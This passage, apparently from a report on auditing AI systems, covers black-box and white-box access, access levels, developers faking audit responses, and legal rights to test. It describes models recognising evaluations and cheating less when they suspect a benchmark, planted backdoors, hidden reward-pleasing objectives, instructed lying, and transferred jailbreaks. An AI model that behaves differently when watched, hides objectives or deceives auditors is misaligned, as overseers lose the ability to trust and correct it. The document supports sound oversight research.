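If $n$ trials produce no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about $3/n$. The earlier claim about file formats allowed two changed labels in 100, so an auditor could support it by testing 150 CVs and finding no failures. If one CV failed, the auditor would need to test about 240 in total. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and a tool that just met that standard could still mislabel 1,000 of a million applicants.

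The rule assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the tool will meet in use. Three thousand rewordings of one CV are much weaker evidence than 3,000 different CVs. The rule also doesn't apply to deliberate attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. An attacker who tries fifty versions of a hidden instruction needs only one to work, so the auditor has to search for weaknesses as an attacker would. If the auditor finds none, the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how thorough the search was.

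In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures consistency on easy questions. They began with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four close variants of one task.

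The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family of question variants only if it answered every variant correctly across repeated attempts. The same models scored 100% when given several chances, so they could do the tasks but did not do them every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

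Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The drop still matters. If an agent has to complete 23 steps, each with a 97% chance of success and no opportunity to correct a mistake, it will fail about half the time. A single-try score of 97% could look adequate for a chatbot and still be too low for an agent that works unsupervised.

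The exam cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use, because its designers kept a starting question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong in four tries. It better shows where models fail. Visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of wrong attempts and miscounted objects 23%. The developers keep 432 questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

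### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which lets them collect a system's outputs. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's structure before training. Any of these can expose bad practice, but none determines how the trained model behaves, because models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only testing the trained model gives direct evidence about it.

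Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in testing outputs alone. The developer need not reveal its code or data, and the auditor can test the system before release, on situations that have not yet come up. The same test still works after the developer replaces the model, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. Software is also easier to test this way than people are. An auditor could not realistically ask a company's hiring managers to judge 48,000 CVs, and managers who knew about the audit might answer differently than usual.

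Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. A developer could make the system produce different outputs during an audit, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as an open problem. They also accept that outputs cannot show what a developer intended or why a particular applicant was rejected. Their position is therefore compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit.

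Cen and Alur's second proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which forces the auditor to say who has to prove what. Suppose the standard allows a fairness gap of up to $\eta$, and the tool's true selection rates for groups A and B are $r_A$ and $r_B$. An auditor who presumes that the tool complies tests

$$H_0: |r_A-r_B| \le \eta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |r_A-r_B| > \eta$$

and reports a violation only if the evidence is strong enough to reject $H_0$. The burden of proof falls on the auditor, and the company has a reason to hand over as little data as possible. Swapping the two hypotheses presumes that the tool does not comply. Now the company has to prove that the gap is small, and it benefits from supplying more data.

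The choice of presumption can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose an audit tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points and tests 1,000 applicants per group, with selection rates near 50% and an observed gap of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. If the tool is presumed to comply, it passes because the auditor has not shown that the gap exceeds 5 points. If it is presumed not to comply, it fails because nobody has shown that the gap is within 5 points. If the observed gap stayed at 3 points, testing about 4,800 applicants per group would bring the whole interval within the tolerance.

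Young and Matthews' results illustrate the difference between proving equal treatment and failing to detect unequal treatment. For every comparison of pain ratings, they could rule out a gap of more than one point on a scale of 0 to 10, so the models could pass even a test that required proof of equal treatment to within a point. The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker. In the smaller of the two studies, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, and they describe this as no detected difference rather than proof that there was none.

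New York City's hiring law leaves unclear whether an auditor should presume that a tool is fair or unfair. As Cen and Alur describe them, the rules require an audit to use enough past decisions to be "statistically significant" but do not name the hypothesis to test. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, and it is, more data will not produce a significant result except by chance. Employers can also choose the period their data cover. Cen and Alur do not recommend one presumption for every case, but a legislator who wants companies to share data has a good reason to make them prove compliance.

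That would be hard on a small employer with few applicants, particularly since the rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex when the applicant has not reported it. The rules do allow test data when there are too few past decisions, and an auditor with black-box access can generate thousands of cases. Those cases show how the tool treats CVs the auditor wrote. The tool's effect on real applicants also depends on who they are and what qualifications they have, and the auditor still needs the employer's records to find that out.

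## What access to internals and records adds

Suppose an auditor submits thousands of invented CVs to the hiring tool and finds that the labels don't differ by name or file format. The results are good evidence about CVs like the ones the auditor wrote, but weaker evidence about unusual CVs. They also don't show why the tool gave a CV a particular label, or whether employers use the same model the auditor tested. Casper and colleagues argue that answering such questions requires access to the model's internals and the developer's records.

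### Where black-box tests fall short

Their main argument is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A test can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that the model has none. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the hiring tool during training, so that it rates any CV containing a certain 12-character code as "strong". Testing 3,000 ordinary CVs would almost certainly not reveal this, because none of them would contain the code.

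Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If the tool never insults applicants in its written summaries, the model may not generate insults, or a separate filter may be removing them. The difference matters if an employer can switch the filter off. When a tool fails, its outputs give few clues about how to repair it. The developer can train the model on the examples that failed, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

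Auditors can't reliably get around this by asking the model to explain its answers. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations tend not to match the reasoning behind their answers. Varying the input and observing the output can also lead auditors to the wrong cause.

In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about how a neural network behaves because most of the behaviour depends on the weights, but that isn't a reason to deny auditors access to the weights.

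### What internals make possible

Even a little grey-box access can save an auditor thousands of queries. A language model that answers "yes" or "no" first computes a probability for each word. If the probability of "yes" for a CV is near 50%, an auditor who can see the probabilities needs one query to find it, while an auditor who sees only the answers has to submit the CV about 9,600 times to estimate it to within one percentage point.

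White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. To fool an image classifier, an auditor can use the gradient to calculate which pixels to alter instead of trying changes at random. Text is harder because words cannot change by small amounts, but some algorithms use gradients to choose which words to swap. They often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of. Some of these attacks also work on other models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such an algorithm on an open model and pasting the result into the closed models. Auditors with black-box access can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access, at least when a similar open model exists.

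The auditor can also change the activations directly and see whether the model misbehaves. This latent-space attack can expose a failure even if the auditor has not found an input that triggers it. A model that withstands such attacks gives stronger assurance than one that has only withstood attacks on its inputs. A failure under a latent-space attack is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have forced the model into a state that no real input would produce.

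Activations may also show what information a model is using. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of the chatbot doing this or not doing it. If nobody could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers. However, auditors usually look for this information with a probe, a small model trained to read the activations, and a poor probe may miss information that is there.

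A related technique could help audit the hiring tool, because changing the name on a CV may change more than the applicant's apparent sex. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes concept erasure, which removes a feature such as gender from the model's internal representation. If the tool's decisions change after the auditor erases gender, the tool was probably using it.

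Finally, white-box access allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge behind the refused answers often remains, and fine-tuning on a few examples can make it accessible again. An auditor who fine-tunes a model can estimate what a customer or a thief could get out of it.

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques, so they did not measure how much each one improves an audit. They also accept that methods for interpreting internals are imperfect.

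### What records make possible

Records help the auditor decide what to test. If the developer of the hiring tool trained it on past decisions by companies that hired few women, the auditor has an obvious reason to look for a gap between men and women. The developer's test results show what the developer has already covered, so the auditor can spend limited time on something else. Working code helps too, because setting up fine-tuning for a large model without it can take weeks of experiments.

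Auditors can also find problems in the records themselves. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier checks had overlooked. Access to internal tests, emails and staff can also help auditors establish how a company behaved, such as whether Workday knew of a disparity and what it did about it. They could not learn this from any number of CVs.

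But a system's records may be incomplete or out of date, and a company can choose which ones to hand over. In a 2019 paper on "stealthily biased sampling", Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed that a company could pick a sample of its past decisions that looked fair even though the full set was not. An auditor therefore needs some control over which records the company supplies, as well as permission to read them.

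### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, intended for testing dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and not for fairness audits. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

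| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and a switch for the safety filters | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days | Models with much greater abilities |
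| AL3 | Activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Contents of the datasets, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | Major advances, or when the release decision depends on the result |

AL1 counts as black-box access but gives an evaluator far more than a customer gets. An evaluator who can turn off the filters can tell whether the model or the filter is preventing a harmful answer.

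Developers have often given evaluators less time than AL1 requires. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so they may not have known about private arrangements.

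### How a developer can mislead an auditor

Access at any of these levels is much less useful if the developer does not show the auditor the real system. The tool described earlier selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B. If the developer knows which queries come from the auditor, it can replace the responses for 15 rejected applicants in group B with the tool's real outputs for other, successful CVs. The auditor then counts 60 selections in each group and finds no gap.

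The developer could instead send all the auditor's queries to a fairer substitute model and keep using the original for customers. Researchers call this kind of manipulation fairwashing. The developer could also show the auditor the real model and change it after the audit. This need not be dishonest, because developers routinely update their products. But the audit would no longer describe the product on sale.

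Research on these tricks mostly shows what a dishonest developer could do, and it does not show how often companies do it. The possibility is still a good reason to check the evidence, and researchers have proposed several ways to do so.

An auditor can check a company's answers by comparing them with answers from another source. Bourrée and colleagues suggest comparing the results on a platform's public website with the platform's official responses to the auditor. This works for a search engine, whose results anyone can see. It would be harder for the hiring tool, because only employers see the labels. Even where public results exist, the auditor has to rule out innocent causes of any differences, such as personalisation.

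Cryptography offers another defence against swapping models during an audit. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can commit to one model and then prove that each answer came from it, without revealing the weights. But a proof covers only the answers it comes with, so customers' answers would need proofs too before anyone could be sure they came from the audited model. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

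### When the model recognises a test

Outputs can mislead even if the developer is honest. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figures on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

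The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of ordinary work that the model mistakes for a test. A model that suspected a test everywhere could not limit its good behaviour to actual tests. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

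Some evidence suggests that models look better than they are when they are aware of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

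*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. It compares how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

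These results may be consistent. The line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating told the model both that there was a benchmark and what it measured. If a model's behavior depends on what it thinks a test is for, a wrong guess can make its score too low and a right guess can make it too high. In that case, an auditor cannot correct for test awareness by lowering every model's score.

All the defences need more than the model's answers. A developer can compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and simulated deployment among the company's methods. Outsiders would need usage records to compare tests with real use, and even a good match covers only situations that have already come up. An auditor with white-box access can try to suppress the model's awareness and repeat the test, but this works only if the auditor can find the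 awareness in the activations and remove it without changing anything else. Reading the model's written reasoning is easier, but the 2.3% disclosure rate for Opus 4.6 suggests that an auditor would miss most cases.

### Measuring what access is worth

So far, arguments for deeper access have relied mainly on what it makes possible. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps in three simulated audits and compared it with more queries and more computing power.

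Charnock and colleagues argued that different aspects of access do not seem to substitute for one another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find by querying a model, even if the auditor has the full training dataset. But they allowed that seeing probabilities could partly make up for a short deadline. Goyal and colleagues later looked directly for such trade-offs. If an auditor with 1,000 queries and no access to internals does as well as one with 100 queries and some access to them, a company that wants to protect its model could offer the extra queries instead.

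In each simulated audit, a small neural network acts as the auditor. This probe receives the information $S$ that an auditor could see and estimates the property $\psi$ that the audit is about, such as the size of a fairness gap:

$$\hat{\psi} = h(S)$$

The researchers train the probe $h$ on examples with known answers, then score it on examples it has not seen. They repeat this for many combinations of access ($\ell$), number of queries ($n$) and probe size ($p$), which stands for the auditor's computing power. $P(\ell, n, p)$ is the best score for each combination. Combinations with the same $P$ form a level curve, which shows how many extra queries would make up for a given loss of access.

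At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's output. The next level adds the raw score or the word probabilities. Later levels add the hidden layers, which are the successive stages of the model's computation, starting with those nearest the output and working back towards the input.

| Audit | Models audited | Queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 for each estimate | Average error in the gap |
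| Detect a response to the wrong input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUROC |
| Detect a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | AUROC |

AUROC measures how well a detector separates two classes. Here it is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen faked response or lie than to a randomly chosen honest response. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

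### Fairness gaps depend on the number of queries

For the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers that take five numbers as input, one of which marks a person's group, and output yes or no. During training, they rewarded some classifiers for having a gap between groups and penalised others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

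With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, using the most queries instead of the fewest reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. One would expect this, because the outputs already contain the answer and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

A larger probe also helped, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this is weak evidence of how much computing a real fairness audit needs, because an auditor can simply calculate each group's selection rate and subtract one from the other. The probe had to learn to do something similar from raw inputs and the distances between them, which came to 5,450 numbers for 100 queries. With that many numbers to take in, a probe limited to 10,000 parameters could have layers only two neurons wide.

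The experiment may also understate the value of probabilities for language models. These classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, so the probabilities have no random variation to remove. An auditor would gain more from seeing the probabilities of a language model that answers "yes" to the same CV on some tries and "no" on others.

### Faked responses leave traces inside the model

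The second audit simulated the trick with the 15 rejected applicants. For each query, the developer returned either the classifier's real response or its response to a different input that produced the opposite answer. The audit tested whether the probe could distinguish the two.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so the auditor would have to know the model already to notice a wrong one. Access to internals raised the AUROC. Averaged over all the query and computing budgets, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details that later layers discard.

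These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is better than chance but well short of reliable. The average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped, but only up to about 100 per model, and bigger probes rarely helped.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute input that the classifier was about as confident about as the original. In a simpler version, it chose the most similar input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to lie near the classifier's borderline between yes and no, so their raw scores were suspiciously close to zero, and an auditor who could see only the raw score could still catch the fakes almost perfectly.

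The simulated developer returned real activations, but for the wrong input. A more determined developer could fake the activations too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, since the fakes would have to be consistent across many layers and with the output, but they did not test it. An auditor who could run the model without the developer's help would not need a probe, because any substituted response would differ from the auditor's own result. The developer could then deceive the auditor only by handing over the wrong model.

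### Lie detectors work best on familiar lies

The third audit used real language models and an existing collection of labelled lies, Liars' Bench. The models had to say whether a simple statement was true, and some had instructions to deceive the user. For example, when asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama falsely replied that it is a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally gave the right answer. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

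Access mattered most here too, but mainly access to one hidden layer. On average, the layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More replies could not fully replace that layer. With 3,000 replies and no hidden layers, the detector reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 replies and one layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer, it reached 0.98.

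Full access raised the detector's score by 0.21 on Mistral, from 0.78 with the text alone, but by only 0.08 on Gemma, from 0.91. Mistral was also the exception to the overall pattern, because more data could make up for missing layers and deeper layers kept helping. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The text-only detector was a weak baseline. It received a compressed count of the words in each reply, without their order, and could not look anything up. A human auditor who knows that Bishkek is a city would catch the lie immediately. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods might do better with the same resources, so their scores are lower bounds. The advantage of seeing internals could be much smaller for lies that an auditor can check against the facts.

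The detectors' biggest problem was with kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In one kind, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful intent. In another, a model in a similar situation deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the multiple-choice lies, it fell to about chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). When detectors had access to hidden layers, more training data usually made the results on unfamiliar lies worse. More access also made them worse for some kinds of lies.

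One likely reason is that the detector partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. The detector was not given the instruction, but the model had processed it before replying, so the instruction could have left a trace in the activations. A model that lies for some other reason would not have that trace. An auditor looking for spontaneous lies would then have a tool that detects when a model is following an instruction to deceive.

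Even a good detector would be hard to use if lies are rare. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is a lie, and the detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15% of the flags would be correct.

### How far the measurements apply

Goyal and colleagues designed their framework for researchers who control everything in the experiment. They used about 1,050 classifiers to train the detector of faked responses, and they knew which responses were fake. An auditor usually faces one developer, which will not supply labelled examples of its own cheating. The auditor could train a detector on other models, but detectors can do badly outside the setting they were trained in, as the results for unfamiliar lies show.

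The first two audits also used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data. A classifier with five inputs and three small hidden layers has little in common with a language model that reads whole CVs. The finding about fairness gaps probably still applies to larger models, because it follows from the definition of a gap, but there is less reason to expect the figures for faked responses to hold.

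The fairness figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from plots that show the best of 64 runs on the test data. A real auditor would not know which run was best.

### Searching for an unknown problem

In all three simulations the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective of pleasing the automated scorers used in its training, including by exploiting the scorers' mistakes. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

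This is the most direct evidence that deeper access helps auditors find a problem nobody has described to them, but the experiment was small. Only one team had black-box access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show whether they needed both. The researchers had also planted an objective for the teams to find, whereas most auditors do not know whether there is anything to find.

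Other evidence suggests that the advantage can be small. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which deception detectors that read a model's internals only slightly outperformed detectors that did not. In the auditing game, however, the teams could investigate whatever looked odd and change their approach, while a detector only scores the replies it receives. A skilled auditor may get much of the benefit of access from this freedom, which the simulations did not measure.

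### Which questions need which access

The evidence does not support a single level of access for every audit. For the hiring tool, it points to something like this:

| Question | Access most likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the tool treat matched CVs differently? | Black-box, with enough queries |
| Do real applicants from one group do worse? | Records of applications and decisions |
| Does an ordinary change, such as a new file format, alter the label? | Black-box |
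| Could a skilled attacker make the tool fail? | White-box and black-box attacks together |
| Is the tool using an applicant's sex to decide? | Black-box for a first indication, white-box to test the cause |
| Did this response come from this CV and this model? | Internals, or a second source of outputs |
| Did the developer know about a problem? | Records and staff |
| Does the model have an objective nobody has described? | White-box and training data, on limited evidence |

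An auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap should therefore negotiate for more queries and for data on real applicants before asking for the weights. The company is also more likely to agree to these requests, because neither exposes its model's internals.

That advice assumes that the outputs are genuine. In the simulations, the auditor measuring fairness gaps always received real responses. The auditor trying to detect faked responses did no better than chance when it had only yes-or-no answers. If a company can tell which queries come from the auditor and would lose business by failing, it could fake its responses, and ten times as many queries would then only give a more precise estimate of a false number. In that case, the auditor needs enough access to check where the responses came from, even though the fairness gap can be calculated from outputs alone.

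## Legal rights to test and to obtain data

Outsiders who want to check an AI system without the company's agreement depend on the law. The law deals separately with whether they may test the system, whether the company must give them data, and whether the company must undergo an audit, so having one of these rights does not bring the others. New York City, for example, requires employers to have their hiring tools audited, but rejected applicants have no right to see the data behind the audit.

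### Testing without permission

Most AI products require an account, and anyone who opens one accepts the company's terms of service. These usually include a usage policy that bans activities such as getting round safety filters or generating hate speech. This is a problem for auditors, who test whether a model will produce hate speech by trying to make it do so. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms let them close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or even sue the researcher.

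They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist whose tests showed that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". This evidence comes mostly from people who went ahead with their research, so it may understate how much the terms deter others.

In the United States, testers have also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue. If breaking a website's terms counts as unauthorised access, signing up under an invented name could be a crime, which would make many audits with artificial accounts illegal.

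Christian Sandvig, who had proposed such audits in 2014, challenged the Act in court with several other researchers. Two of them planned to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal trial court held that breaking a public website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, though other courts do not have to follow that decision. The court then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer faced a threat of prosecution.

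The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse access they already have. The Court left open whether a written policy is enough to put something off limits or whether a technical barrier, such as a password, is needed. An auditor who sends unusual questions to a chatbot from an ordinary account therefore faces a fairly low legal risk under the Act. The risk is higher for an auditor who returns under a new name after a ban.

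Neither ruling stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. In 2022 hiQ Labs, which had been collecting public LinkedIn profiles, won a preliminary ruling under the Act in an appeals court. But later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could also use Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against testers. The section lets companies sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in 2024. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

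### Promises not to punish testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers give good-faith testers a safe harbour, a promise of protection from legal action or loss of their accounts. Under the legal part, a company would agree not to sue and to treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law. Under the technical part, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.

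A malicious user could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the tester did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. That works for lawsuits, because a court can review the tester's conduct afterward, but less well for suspensions, because a company often has to decide whether to block an account before it knows who is behind it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or that an independent body could review appeals. Advance vetting would do little for user auditors who belong to no institution, so the appeals process matters more for them.

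A company also cannot promise immunity from prosecution. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". But a later administration can change that policy, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

In early 2024, companies' existing safe harbours for testers mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

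Testers also need somewhere to report flaws, particularly since one flaw may affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three measures modelled on software security: a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

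The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most of the 2024 promises. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow similar rules of conduct. But this commitment covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted and large-scale dangers that the code calls systemic risks, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias from an ordinary account cannot rely on it.

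### Requesting data under the Digital Services Act

Permission to test does not give an auditor a company's records. The clearest legal route to those is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A request for internal data goes through four steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many large platforms is Ireland. The researcher can also apply through the regulator at home, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
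2. The regulator in the platform's country vets the application. Applicants have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They may ask only for data that the project needs, and they have to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
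4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create serious risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights, or the platform's measures against those risks. Detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025 give examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations and results of tests on new features. This data is much closer to the outside-the-box evidence an auditor needs than anything a scraper could collect.

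Article 40 also covers data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers apply to the platform directly for this data, and those at nonprofits can also qualify. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. These cases don't show how well the newer route to internal data works.

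Article 40 leaves out most AI systems because it covers only platforms above a size threshold. A university researcher could use it to request data on how LinkedIn, which is on the EU's list, recommends jobs to men and women, but not to ask Workday how Candidate Skills Match labels applicants. Hartmann and colleagues call this a regulatory gap, because the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no equivalent right. They want amendments giving outsiders access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want journalists and campaigning organisations to have access to platforms' data, since these groups have often found problems despite lacking the credentials that Article 40 requires.

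### Regulators, public auditors and courts

Regulators can demand more than researchers can. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order a large platform to explain its algorithms and give officials access to them. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it already has is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. For these evaluations, it can request access to the model, including its source code.

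Public audit offices can examine the government's own use of AI and how well agencies enforce the law, but they have to know which systems exist. In August 2026, the New York State Comptroller followed up on an earlier audit of AI in New York City's government. City & State New York (2026) reports that the city was relying on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they used. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

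Courts can order a company to disclose evidence to the other side in a lawsuit. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Few auditors could obtain a sample like that by asking. Legal privilege can block disclosure, as it did with Workday's bias tests. Litigation is also slow and expensive, and confidentiality orders often limit the evidence to the parties' lawyers and experts.

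### What New York City's audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a separate duty, the duty to undergo an audit. Since July 2023, an employer has been allowed to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

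The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The rates are 51.7% and 43.6%, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

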